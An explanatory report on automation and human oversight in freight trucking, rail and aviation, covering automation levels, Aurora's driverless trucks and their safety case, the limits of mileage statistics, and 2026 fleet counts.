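# Automation and human oversight in freight trucking, rail and aviation

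## What does automation take over, and what must a person be able to do to oversee it?

Freight automation uses sensors, software and data links to do work that drivers, train crews, pilots and traffic controllers would otherwise do. Its extent differs by mode. Some trucks now run on public highways with nobody in the cab. A freight train in the United States commonly carries a crew of two, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Freight Rail Automation* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. In Western Australia, the mining company Rio Tinto has since 2019 run iron-ore trains that generally need a person in the cab only when entering or leaving the ports. Cargo aircraft fly most of each trip on autopilot with pilots on board. Much air freight also travels in the holds of passenger aircraft, and human controllers manage the airspace for all of these flights.

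In each of these cases, a person still oversees the software. Oversight here means being able to notice when the automation is going wrong and do something useful about it. Whether anyone can do this depends on which part of the work the software has taken over. Words like "driverless" and "autonomous" don't reliably indicate which part that is.

### Operating, protecting and managing traffic

Moving freight safely involves three jobs. Operating a vehicle means steering, accelerating and braking. Protecting it means stepping in when whoever operates it is about to do something dangerous. Managing traffic means deciding which vehicle may use which stretch of track or airspace, and when. *User-Centered Design for Railroad Automation* (Cowen, Haaren and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US rail safety regulator, lists a separate subsystem of train control for each job: automatic train operation,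 automatic train protection and automatic train supervision.

The three can be automated separately. Positive train control (PTC), the US system that brakes a train when its crew is about to pass a limit on speed or movement, automates only protection. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* lists the events it should prevent: collisions between trains, derailments from excess speed, entry into a work zone, and movement through a switch left in the wrong position. If a train is running too fast towards a work zone, PTC warns the crew, then applies the brakes if they do nothing. The crew drives the rest of the time. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026) describes PTC as a "safety overlay". By the end of 2020, PTC was working on all 57,536 route miles where US law requires it.

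Trip Optimizer, a commercial product that Cowen and colleagues describe, by contrast works the throttle and brakes to save fuel, allowing for terrain, speed restrictions and the make-up of the train. This is automated operation, which a train can have with or without positive train control (PTC).

Traffic management can also be automated independently of the other two. Software may be flying an airliner while a human controller tells its crew where to go. The controller's main duty is separation, which means keeping aircraft at least a minimum distance apart (5 nautical miles in much en-route airspace). Other staff handle flow management, adjusting routes and departure times so that no airport or section of airspace has more traffic than it can take. For example, when thunderstorms reduce the number of landings an airport can accept, they hold flights bound for it at their departure gates.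 On many railways, by contrast, signalling equipment keeps the trains apart and a person drives. Roads have hardly any traffic management in this sense, so whoever or whatever drives a truck must also keep it clear of other vehicles.

### The levels for road vehicles

The usual scale for road vehicles comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering society SAE International. It sorts driving features into six levels by whether a person or the system does each part of the driving. Driving covers steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. Choosing the destination and departure time, as a dispatcher might for a truck, does not count as driving.

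| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Coping with a failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A user who stands ready | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
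| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The steps that matter for oversight are in the middle of the table. At Level 3 the software takes over the watching. At Level 4 it also takes over responding to its own failures, and any people in the vehicle become passengers.

From Level 3 upwards, the hardware and software together form an automated driving system (ADS), which does the whole driving task within stated conditions. A feature that handles all the driving in freeway traffic jams is an ADS, but adaptive cruise control is not. Those conditions, called the operational design domain, are the roads, weather, speeds and hours for which the system's makers designed it. One of SAE's examples is a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day, on prescribed roads only.

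When an automated driving system cannot continue, the vehicle needs to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop on the shoulder. A Level 4 vehicle with a failed component might switch on its hazard lights, pull over, park and call for help. A Level 3 system may instead alert its user to take over, and SAE expects it to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the alert.

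An automation level records what the designers expect the person to do, not whether the person does it. SAE International states that a driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. Automatic emergency braking does not raise a vehicle's level, because it intervenes only briefly and does not change who or what is driving. The levels therefore measure software's share of the driving, and a Level 0 truck may still have considerable automated protection.

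When nobody is in the cab, any human help has to come from a distance. In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle information or approves a manoeuvre while the vehicle keeps control of steering and braking. For example, if a truck stops for a large object in its lane, the assistant might look through the truck's cameras, see that the object is an empty bag, and tell the truck to proceed. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over a data link, perhaps to bring a broken-down delivery vehicle back to its yard. Railways similarly use remotely controlled locomotives, mostly in yards, where federal rules limit them to 15 mph, according to the Congressional Research Service.

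### Grades for trains, and no agreed scale for aircraft

Trains have a scale of their own, the grades of automation (GoA). The Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from the British rail regulator, reproduces the table that defines them from the standard EN 62267. In outline:

| Grade | The system ensures | Staff remain responsible for |
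|---|---|---|
| GoA 0, on-sight | Control of the points | Everything else |
| GoA 1, non-automated | Safe route and separation, and part of the speed supervision | Driving, obstacles, doors, emergencies |
| GoA 2, semi-automated | Safe speed as well | Acceleration and braking, obstacles, doors, emergencies |
| GoA 3, driverless | Acceleration, braking and obstacles as well | Emergencies, putting the train into service, sometimes doors |
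| GoA 4, unattended | All of these, with nobody on board | Emergencies, in part, from a control centre |

UITP's *Automated metros*, a page from the international public transport association, gives a tram in street traffic as an example of GoA 0. The regulator's table lists acceleration and braking at GoA 2 as the staff's responsibility, with a note that technical systems may do the work. On many GoA 2 metro lines, the driver starts the train and watches the track while software drives it to the next station. The word "driverless" can mislead, since a GoA 3 train has no driver but does have an attendant. Even at GoA 4, people in the control centre may still have to deal with a fire or an evacuation. The standard is for urban passenger lines, so several of its functions concern doors and platforms and do not apply to a coal train.

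Aviation has several scales for automation but has not agreed on one. Newman (2020), in *Coming to Terms*, complained that the industry had produced multiple "levels of autonomy" without clearly defining autonomy, though he thought a consensus was emerging. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) still cited terminology from several bodies, including SAE's levels for road vehicles.

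According to the *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Panel (RPASP) Working Paper*, automation has many dimensions, and a useful description names the particular system, task and context. This is the best reason for the lack of a single scale. For example, software may be holding an airliner's heading, altitude and speed while the crew handles the radio and the flaps, and a controller on the ground keeps it clear of other aircraft. Ten minutes later, the work may be divided differently. A single number for the whole aircraft would leave out most of what an overseer needs to know.

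The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ranks AI-based systems from Level 0 to Level 3 by their relation to the human user. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, and at Level 2 it takes automatic decisions or actions under human oversight. At Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time, and EASA envisages that the user may be remote or absent. The scale leaves out conventional autopilots, which fly most of the trip, because they are not AI-based systems in this sense. The scale is also not settled law. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes a 2025 proposal for general guidance on Levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal, due in 2026, to incorporate that guidance into the rules for particular parts of aviation.

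### Four tests of oversight

A level or grade identifies who is supposed to act, but it doesn't show whether they can. Engineers often answer that question by saying whether the person is in the loop or on the loop. A person in the loop must act or approve before the system acts, while a person on the loop watches and may intervene. The Office of Rail and Road puts someone in the loop when obstacle detection stops an unattended train. Before the train moves again, an authorised person should record the suspected cause and confirm that it is safe to continue. A locomotive engineer watching Trip Optimizer control the throttle is on the loop. But a person can be in or on the loop and still have no real power to change the outcome.

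Cowen and colleagues want operators to have insight into what the system is doing, authority over it, and a way to retake control quickly. SAE International requires the standby user at Level 3 to be qualified, able to operate the vehicle and receptive to its alerts. Together, these requirements support four tests, though neither source presents a checklist.

The person must know what is happening. SAE distinguishes monitoring from being receptive, which is like being able to hear a fire alarm without having watched it. A Level 2 driver must monitor the road, while a Level 3 user need only be receptive and may have to work out the whole scene after the alert sounds. A remote assistant is in an even harder position, because the assistance begins when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. If the software misreads the road without detecting a problem, it sends no request, and nobody knows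 about the error unless someone is also watching the video.

The person must have the authority to intervene, but designers may limit that authority as automation increases. Systems at Levels 1 to 3 disengage as soon as the user asks. A Level 4 or 5 system may delay disengaging, and its designers may rule out human takeover altogether to reduce the risk of a crash. They may be right, since a startled passenger who grabs the wheel at speed can cause one.

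There must be time to act, which depends on speed, distance and how long the person takes to understand the problem.

Finally, the person needs the skill and the controls to intervene. A remote assistant, for example, has no brake pedal. Skill matters most in manual reversion, the return to human operation after automation fails or someone switches it off. This happens when air traffic controllers lose a computer system and track flights on paper strips. People who have not done the work by hand for years may see the problem and have the authority to intervene, but do it badly.

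Passing these tests for one vehicle does not mean passing them for a fleet. In a common-mode failure, one cause disables many vehicles, or a system and its backup, at the same time. If a faulty software update stopped 200 trucks at once, ten remote assistants would have 20 calls each, and traffic behind the last trucks to get help would wait a long time.

### How much time is there?

Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that a person needs ten seconds to notice an alert, understand the scene and act. Real times vary a good deal.

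A truck at 65 mph covers about 29 metres a second, so it travels about 290 metres in those ten seconds. If the driver was already watching the road and reacts in two seconds, the truck travels about 58 metres before the driver responds, which leaves room to brake or steer around many hazards. A driver who was doing something else can take over only if the software keeps driving competently in the meantime. A remote driver has the same problem, plus the delay on the data link. A remote assistant can usefully do slower work, such as drawing a path around road construction or releasing a truck that has already stopped, but emergency braking has to happen on the truck.

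Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing head-on at 900 knots meet in 20 seconds. In that time a controller would have to spot the conflict, radio an instruction and wait for a crew to respond, which leaves time for perhaps one attempt. An aircraft gaining on another at 50 knots takes six minutes to close the same gap. Controllers do their useful work early, since even the head-on pair has 200 seconds left at 50 nautical miles. Very late in an encounter, the better hope is the on-board collision-avoidance equipment, which issues instructions to climb or descend. Pilots can follow these within seconds if they are at the controls.

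A loaded freight train may need more than a mile to stop. Steady braking from 50 mph over exactly one mile takes about 144 seconds, and a ten-second delay beforehand adds about 220 metres. Quick reactions help, but if a car stalls on a crossing half a mile ahead, even an alert engineer can only slow the train and sound the horn before hitting it. Stopping in time requires information about the track beyond the engineer's view, which can come from a signal, a dispatcher's radio call or PTC, which calculates where braking must begin. A dispatcher hundreds of miles away can hold a train well before a blocked track if someone has reported the blockage.

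Once a truck or train has stopped, a remote operator can spend ten minutes on the problem, although a truck stopped in a live lane or a train stopped across a junction creates new problems. An aircraft in cruise cannot stop, so someone or something must keep flying it until it lands. With no capable pilot on board, rescue from the ground would require either automation that can still land the aircraft or a remote pilot with full controls and a link that stays connected until landing.

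When a hazard develops faster than anyone can respond, safety depends on work that engineers finish before the trip begins. They usually present that work as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a truck with no one in the cab, the safety case would have to show, among many other things, that the truck can still stop safely after its main computer fails.

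## How does a driverless truck drive, and what shows that it is safe?

A truck with nobody in the cab repeats the same cycle many times a second. It measures its surroundings, estimates what other road users are doing and will do next, picks a path, and steers and brakes to follow it. Meanwhile, a separate monitor checks that the equipment still works. Aurora, a Pittsburgh company, published one of the fuller public accounts of such a system, *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), shortly before its first driverless freight runs in Texas. Because the report is a company's description of its own product, it is a better guide to the design than to how well the design performs.

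### From sensors to steering

Aurora's trucks carry cameras, radar and lidar. Cameras pick up the colour and fine detail of traffic lights, signs and lane markings. Radar bounces radio waves off objects and works well in rain and fog, which interfere with cameras and lidar. Lidar uses laser light to measure how far away things are, which gives the software a three-dimensional picture.

Conventional lidar sends out short laser pulses and times their return. The software finds another vehicle's speed by comparing its position from one moment to the next. Aurora's long-range lidar, FirstLight, varies the frequency of its light instead. An approaching or receding object shifts the frequency of the reflection, so the sensor measures distance and relative speed together. Aurora says that FirstLight can detect and track objects more than 450 metres away, and that at highway speeds it detects them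 nearly nine seconds earlier than conventional lidar.

The software combines these readings to work out what is around the truck, where each object is and how fast it is moving. It also compares them with a detailed map to find the truck's own position. If one truck finds a closed lane, Aurora can correct the map and send the correction to every other truck, so a mistaken correction could also reach them all.

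The software then predicts what other vehicles will do. A car on an entrance ramp alongside the truck may speed up and merge ahead or slow down and merge behind, depending partly on what the truck does. The software has to allow for both possibilities until the car's movement shows which it is doing. Financial Express, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes one driverless truck letting cars merge and another changing lanes to leave room for a truck stopped on the shoulder. Trucks will also encounter unfamiliar objects. If a helicopter landed on the highway, for example, Aurora expects the software to track it and steer around it without any training on aircraft.

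Aurora combines fixed rules with machine learning to choose a truck's path. The rules, which it calls "invariants", include stopping at red lights. Within those rules, a model trained on the behaviour of expert human drivers works out how to drive smoothly. Engineers can check written rules directly, which is an advantage over a purely learned planner. However, the truck can only follow the red-light rule if its cameras detect the light. Finally, the software turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking commands, and it revises the path as traffic changes.

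### Why a loaded truck has to see further than a car

Stopping distance is the distance a vehicle travels before its brakes take hold plus the distance it travels while slowing to a stop. For speed v, delay t and steady deceleration a, the total is vt + v²/(2a).

Aurora's trucks cruise at 65 mph, about 29 metres per second. If the software takes one second in total to respond and build up air pressure in the brakes, the truck travels 29 metres before it starts to slow. If the loaded truck then slows by 4 metres per second every second on a dry road, it travels another 106 metres, for a total of 135 metres. A car with the same delay that slows by 7 metres per second every second stops in about 89 metres. These decelerations are assumed, and real ones vary with tyres, brakes, load and slope.

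Extra weight only partly explains why a truck takes longer to stop than a car, because it also presses the tyres harder onto the road, which gives them more grip for braking. Truck tyres generally grip less well than car tyres for the weight they carry, and air brakes respond more slowly than a car's hydraulic brakes. A truck is also less able to swerve, since a sudden turn can roll a loaded trailer.

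On a wet road the truck might manage only half that deceleration, and would need about 240 metres to stop. Nine seconds at 65 mph is about 260 metres, so Aurora's comparison implies that conventional lidar detects an object at roughly 190 metres. A truck relying on conventional lidar alone would hit a stationary obstacle on the wet road at more than 30 mph. Detection at 450 metres leaves about 210 metres, or seven seconds, to spare. The software may need several of those seconds, because the first faint reflection isn't enough to distinguish a stalled car from an empty box.

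### What the backups cover

A driverless truck needs backup systems that take over automatically, because nobody is in the cab to turn the wheel by force if the power steering fails. Aurora lists backups for steering, braking, computing, communication, energy storage, and power and motion management. At a dedicated plant, the engineering company Roush installs these systems on the second-generation trucks that Aurora launched in July 2026, according to FreightWaves, a freight news site.

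Duplication works very well against independent failures. Suppose, for illustration, that a brake controller fails once in 10,000 hours. Two independent controllers would both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But if one failure in a hundred is a common-mode failure, which disables both controllers at once, perhaps through a bug in shared software, they would fail together about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often. The value of a backup therefore depends heavily on how separate it is from the main system. Aurora considers it very unlikely that a single cause would disable both a system and its backup, but it gives no figure.

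Backups also do little to prevent misjudgement. If two working computers run the same software on the same sensor data, both may classify a pale trailer as sky. Engineers therefore use ISO 26262 for malfunctions, such as a failed controller, and ISO 21448 for equipment that works as its makers intended but isn't good enough for the situation.

Under the ISO 21448 approach, Aurora sorts driving situations by whether the truck can handle them and whether the engineers know about them. Icy roads are a known danger that the truck can't handle, so Aurora doesn't send trucks out on ice. The worst situations are dangerous ones that nobody has thought of. Aurora gives the example of a developer who never considered that a truck might carry wind-turbine blades, so the software tracks the oversized load badly. Aurora says its own trucks have encountered such loads and can handle them. Testing can reduce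 the number of unknown dangerous situations, but no one can count how many remain.

### One blown tyre, from detection to the shoulder

Suppose a tyre bursts at 65 mph. Aurora's fault monitor, which continuously checks the whole truck, detects the damage. It then rates the severity of the fault and checks the condition of everything else, because a burst tyre is more serious if a brake controller has already failed. Engineers have decided in advance how the truck should respond to each fault. For a burst tyre, it pulls over when and where it can do so safely.

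The planner must now find a place for the truck to stop. Aurora has marked "preferred pullover" locations on frontage roads just off the highway, where a stopped truck is less likely to be hit and easier to recover. If the truck can't reach one, it uses the shoulder. The truck slows, moves out of traffic and stops, which puts it in its minimal risk condition. Amber lights on the outside flash to warn approaching drivers. None of this has to wait for a person's approval, which avoids delay when the truck is travelling at 29 metres per second.

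"Minimal risk" is a relative term, because stopping on a shoulder beside fast traffic is still dangerous. Some bridges have no shoulder, so a truck with a damaged tyre has to either keep driving or stop in a lane. Engineers must decide in advance how much further it may drive.

The truck may be able to clean a dirty sensor itself. Nozzles blast the lens with air and washer fluid, which takes a fraction of a second. If the view is still poor, the truck slows down, and if cleaning fails altogether, it pulls over. If the fault clears on the way to a preferred pullover, the truck continues its trip.

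In Aurora's 2025 account, a remote assistance specialist clears the truck to leave after it has stopped and the fault is gone. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) describes newer trucks that can pull over on their own and resume driving when they can. Aurora's specialists see the sensor feeds, and the truck follows their suggestions only if its software determines that the action is safe.

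A stopped driverless truck can't change a tyre, look under its trailer or explain to other motorists what is wrong. It can't put out warning triangles either, but a federal exemption now lets it use flashing beacons instead. According to Financial Express, it can't sound its horn without a person, whether stopped or moving. After a collision, the software immobilises the truck so that it can't roll towards rescuers, who then phone Aurora and open a box of documents on the vehicle. A burst tyre needs a mechanic, and Lockridge reported that in July 2026 Aurora was still arranging for the breakdown services that ordinary fleets use to cover its trucks too.

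### What a safety case contains

That sequence could fail in many ways, for example if the monitor misses the damage or the backup brakes are weaker than specified. The safety case has to show that the risk of such failures is under control.

Aurora (2023) published a framework setting out the upper levels of its argument. The top claim is that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads", and five claims support it. The 2025 safety report is divided in the same way and shows what kind of material belongs under each of the five.

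| Claim | What Aurora has to show | Material that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient | The truck drives safely when everything works | Simulation, track and road tests |
| Fail-safe | It stays acceptably safe when parts fail | Fault detection, backups, stopping manoeuvres |
| Continuously improving | The company finds safety problems and fixes them | Trends in hard braking, investigations |
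| Resilient | It copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | Cybersecurity, crash response |
| Trustworthy | The company behind it manages safety properly | Staff reporting, audits, outside advisers |

Each claim breaks down into narrower ones until a test or document can support each of them. For example, evidence that the truck can still stop after its main computer fails might include the backup computer's specification, a plan for switching off the main computer at various speeds on a track, and measurements of the resulting stops. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* calls this product evidence and distinguishes it from process evidence, which shows that people produced the results with enough rigour, review and independence. Both are necessary, because a good test result means little if the engineers ran the test twenty times and kept only the best run.

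A safety case covers one use of one vehicle under stated conditions. While Aurora had people at the wheel, its case included claims about how they were hired and trained and whether they could take control in time. A case for an empty cab drops those claims and must rely on the software and backups instead. The company must revisit the case when it introduces new routes, trucks or software.

Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. At Aurora this is the Safety Review Board, a group of the company's own senior leaders. When a requirement fails its test, the company identifies the risk, and the board may have it resolved or reduced, or accept it. The board members know the system better than any outsider, but they work for a company that needs to put trucks on the road, which is a good reason to want an outside review too.

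### What the outside review checked

Edge Case, a firm that assesses autonomous systems, reviewed Aurora's safety case over three months in 2026. It concluded that the case was well structured, in line with industry best practice and actively maintained. The reviewers examined the structure of the whole argument but only a sample of the claims, which they chose themselves. They compared the safety case with safety elements from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, and with industry standards including ISO 26262 and UL 4600, which covers the safety of autonomous products.

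This review has some value because outsiders can notice a missing step in an argument that its writers may overlook because they know it so well. Edge Case also picked the sample, so Aurora couldn't steer the reviewers towards its best-supported claims.

A larger sample can establish more, but Edge Case's announcement does not give the size of its sample. Suppose reviewers check 50 claims at random. If one claim in 20 lacks proper support, they have about a 92% chance of finding at least one such claim. If one in 100 does, the chance is about 39%. Even one such claim could lead to a death if it concerns braking. Sampling therefore cannot justify Edge Case's statement that it "confirmed Aurora's safety claims are backed by hard facts", unless the statement refers only to the claims in the sample.

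Such a review also doesn't measure how often the truck will crash. It can confirm that Aurora has a threshold for acceptable risk and evidence of meeting it, but not that the public would accept the same threshold. Aurora hired Edge Case to do the review, and Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case says that he has no part in choosing projects or influencing what its reports say. These ties don't make the findings wrong, but they make the review weaker evidence than one by a regulator or by an assessor with no ties to the company.

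An earlier audit, in 2024, covered Aurora's safety management system. The inspection company TÜV SÜD spent two months reading documents and interviewing staff, and verified that the system was effective. The audit is evidence about how the company handles safety concerns, but only indirect evidence about how the truck drives.

Torc, another developer of driverless trucks, describes a more thorough arrangement, in which a third party assesses the quality and adequacy of the evidence for each claim. If the assessor examines every claim, this removes the sampling problem, though the developer still chooses the assessor.

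Outsiders can read the upper levels of Aurora's framework but not all the evidence beneath them. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports that the Truck Safety Coalition, in opposing the warning-beacon exemption, complained that the technology was entering interstate commerce with "such a scarcity of information". The coalition has a point, because a safety case is more convincing when readers can inspect more of its evidence, and here the public mostly has to rely on summaries.

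### What half a million miles can show

Aurora reported 250,000 driverless miles as of January 2026, nearly 440,000 by the end of June and more than 500,000 in October. Even if no fatal crash occurred in those miles, they may not be enough to show that its trucks are safe.

If fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n miles without a fatal crash, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 500,000 miles, the limit is 6 fatal crashes per million miles, or 600 per 100 million.

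Human drivers do far better than that. NHTSA counted about 5,900 deaths in US crashes involving large trucks in 2022. If large trucks cover a little over 300 billion miles a year, the rate is slightly under 2 deaths per 100 million miles. The rate of fatal crashes is lower, since some crashes kill more than one person. I use 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles as a sensible round benchmark, though it is not an official statistic.

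With this benchmark, one can ask how likely a clean record would be if the software were much worse than a human driver.

| True rate of fatal crashes | Expected number in 500,000 miles | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the benchmark | 0.0075 | 99% |
| 10 times as high | 0.075 | 93% |
| 100 times as high | 0.75 | 47% |
| 400 times as high | 3 | 5% |

A truck with a fatality rate a hundred times the benchmark would have almost an even chance of driving half a million miles without killing anyone. The clean record rules out a catastrophically bad system, but it covers too few miles to show much about whether the truck is safer than a human driver. It is also no evidence that the truck is dangerous.

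Lowering the limit to 1.5 per 100 million miles would take 200 million miles without a fatal crash. Driving that far would take roughly six centuries at the pace of the first nine months of 2026, or two years with 1,000 trucks each driving 100,000 miles a year. Even a truck with half the benchmark rate would have only a 22% chance of covering 200 million miles without a fatal crash. After one fatal crash, the distance needed for the same confidence would rise to about 316 million miles.

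The calculation also treats all miles as alike, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Bad weather constrained driverless running in Texas roughly 40% of the time in 2025, according to the company's announcement in Phoenix Chamber's *Aurora Triples Driverless Network to 10 Routes* (2026). The early miles therefore over-represent good weather, while the human benchmark includes storms, ice and roads the trucks don't use. Aurora also changed the hardware, and completed a new safety case before it launched the second-generation truck in July. How much the older miles count as evidence for the newer truck depends on how similar the two trucks are.

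The trucks also had someone on board for many of the miles. According to FreightWaves, a passive observer had ridden in Aurora's earlier driverless fleet since its public-road debut. Aurora says these observers did not interact with the truck while it was driving itself. If so, the miles still count as evidence about the software.

When Aurora announced January's mileage, it also claimed "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions". This is narrower than claiming zero collisions, because if a car runs into the back of a truck, the company may reasonably attribute the crash to the car's driver. The national death toll includes deaths regardless of who caused the crash, so a fair comparison would count every collision for both driverless and other vehicles, or apply the same test of blame to both. Leaving out crashes attributed to others can also hide a safety problem, since a truck that brakes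 for no good reason can cause a crash that is blamed on someone else.

### Simulation, supervised driving and crash reports

Fatal crashes are too rare for developers to wait for enough of them to judge safety, so they also use simulations. Aurora recreated fatal collisions that happened on its Dallas to Houston route between 2018 and 2022 and involved heavy trucks with human drivers. In 29 of them, Aurora's software could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, and in simulation it prevented all 29. Aurora also runs thousands of variations on the crash types in NHTSA's catalogue. Simulation lets developers test each new version of the software in exactly the same dangerous situation, which is impossible in a road test.

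A computer doesn't get drunk or fall asleep, so it ought to avoid many of the mistakes that people make, and the results for the 29 crashes are encouraging on this point. But every crash in the set began with a human error, so the set excludes crashes that only software would cause. A truck could avoid all 29 and still brake hard for a shadow or fail to recognise a person lying in the road. Aurora's trucks have never encountered anyone lying in a lane on a public road, so the company stages such scenes on test tracks to get data. The simulated result also depends on how accurately Aurora reconstructed each crash and modelled what the sensors would have detected.

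Supervised driving, with a trained operator ready to take over, exposes the software to real traffic. When an operator intervenes, Aurora can replay the event to estimate what the truck would have done if left alone. This catches problems that no engineer thought to simulate. But the safety record of those miles partly reflects the operator's judgement, and the replay can only estimate what would have happened without it. Supervision also doesn't always prevent crashes. In 2022, a TuSimple test truck hit a highway barrier with a safety driver aboard.

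Aurora also tracks more common events, such as hard braking, which happen often enough for a change in their rate to show within weeks. A rising rate is a useful warning that something has gone wrong, but nobody can reliably convert it into a number of deaths.

The remaining evidence is crash reports, which companies must file with NHTSA under a standing order. Companies cannot choose which reportable crashes to disclose, but the reports can appear months later and omit important details. UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed*, relaying the news site Electrek, describes a fatal crash on 31 May 2026, involving a car with driver assistance, that appeared only among September's filings. Tesla withheld the software version and the description of the crash as confidential business information. Similar gaps in a report on a driverless truck would leave outsiders unable to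 tell whether the software had failed or another driver had hit the truck.

Even a complete crash report doesn't include how many miles the company's trucks have driven, so ten crashes in a million miles would look the same as ten in a hundred million. To compare driverless trucks with human drivers, researchers would need a record of every crash and each company's mileage by road type, weather and software version, along with matching figures for ordinary trucks on the same roads.

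## Where do driverless trucks run, who still works on them, and what does the law require?

According to public counts, at most a few dozen trucks were running on American highways with nobody in the cab at the end of 2026, mainly on routes between Texas and Arizona. Several companies also run self-driving trucks with a person on board. News reports often call both kinds "driverless", so fleet figures are hard to interpret without knowing whether the trucks have someone in the cab.

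A safety driver sits behind the wheel and takes over if the software makes a mistake. An observer only watches, sometimes from the driver's seat. Companies don't use these terms consistently. Kodiak, a California developer, calls the person in its highway trucks a "safety observer", even though that person can take control.

### How many cabs are empty?

Aurora had five driverless trucks in October 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025), and ten that December, according to its own *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026). The company cut the number in early 2026 to free capacity for testing new routes and prepare for its second-generation trucks. By autumn it was promising to have 200 by the end of the year.

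Aurora will probably fall well short of its target of 200 trucks by the end of the year. *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026), a German investors' page of 4 December, puts the number at just over 20 "built or in the fleet", with another 20 a week due from early December. Even if the factory reached that rate on 1 December, it would add about 90 trucks by New Year, for a total near 110. The remaining 90 would take until early February. The count of 20 may also date from Aurora's results of 28 October, and a truck that has left the factory isn't necessarily hauling freight. According to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026), management says late parts and quality checks at partner factories slowed assembly.

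Other published figures are higher. The *Wall Street Journal* put the fleet at 30 trucks in October, according to Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?*. Land Line, the magazine of an association of independent truckers, reports in *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026) that Aurora gave its driverless fleet as 109 in April 2026. That can't be a count of trucks in regular driverless service. Aurora's driverless mileage rose from 370,000 in April to nearly 440,000 at the end of June, FreightWaves reports. Divided among 109 trucks, the increase is under 650 miles each, about one trip from Dallas to El Paso. The 109 may include trucks that ran with people at the wheel.

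Most of the Kodiak trucks that run with no one in the cab are in the Permian Basin, an oilfield in West Texas. Kodiak's customer Atlas Energy Solutions, which hauls sand for drilling there, had ten of them in late 2025. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* says the fleet should reach 100 by the summer of 2027. These trucks prove that Kodiak can operate without a driver, but they run on oilfield roads, where traffic is lighter and trucks can usually go slower than on an interstate.

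Kodiak has kept a safety observer on board its highway trucks, including over four years in which it delivered more than 1,300 loads for IKEA, according to Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027*. In September the company said that its trucks were completing the Dallas to Houston run without the observer taking control, and that it would remove the observer by the end of the year, as Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reported. Kodiak's "autonomy readiness" rose from 96% in early October to 99% in November. The percentage tracks progress through the company's own testing checklists and does not directly measure how often the truck would crash. On 1 December, *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) still described the highway launch as near.

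Volvo Autonomous Solutions, the truck maker's self-driving division, also has someone behind the wheel in Texas. It works with two software developers, Aurora and the Canadian company Waabi, and hauls freight with Waabi between Dallas and Houston with an observer in the driver's seat. The division told CBS News (*When will driverless 18-wheelers hit North Texas highways?*) that it would begin driverless runs in early 2027 and might have 300 trucks towards the end of that year.

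Waabi has also begun carrying cement from Dallas to a data-centre site in West Texas. The Russian-language report *Автономные грузовики Waabi уже выполняют перевозки цемента из Далласа на стройку дата-центра* (2026) notes that Waabi does not plan to start driverless operation until 2027, and that the announcement did not give the number of trucks.

| Company | Nobody in the cab | Someone in the cab | Next step it has announced |
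|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Just over 20 trucks built or in the fleet | PACCAR and Volvo trucks, as of July 2026 | 1,000 trucks by the end of 2027 |
| Kodiak | Oilfield sand trucks, ten in late 2025 | Dallas to Houston | Empty cabs on that route, planned for December 2026 |
| Volvo Autonomous Solutions | None | Texas routes | Driverless from early 2027 |
| Waabi | None | Texas routes | Driverless in 2027 |

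Two smaller developers took people out of the cab in narrower settings. Gatik, which moves goods between warehouses and shops on short fixed routes, removed the safety driver from a Walmart route in Arkansas in 2021. Bot Auto, based in Houston, sent out a truck with nobody on board in 2025. A repeated short route or a single demonstration is much easier than daily long-haul service.

### The observer PACCAR asked for

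Aurora began driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks PACCAR, which makes Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks, asked Aurora to put a person in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, although it said the truck did not need anyone there.

PACCAR's request showed that two companies could disagree about whether the same truck was ready. Aurora's safety case had satisfied its own executives but not PACCAR, which built the steering, brakes and axles and would share the blame if one of them failed with nobody on board. The request did not show that Aurora's software was unsafe.

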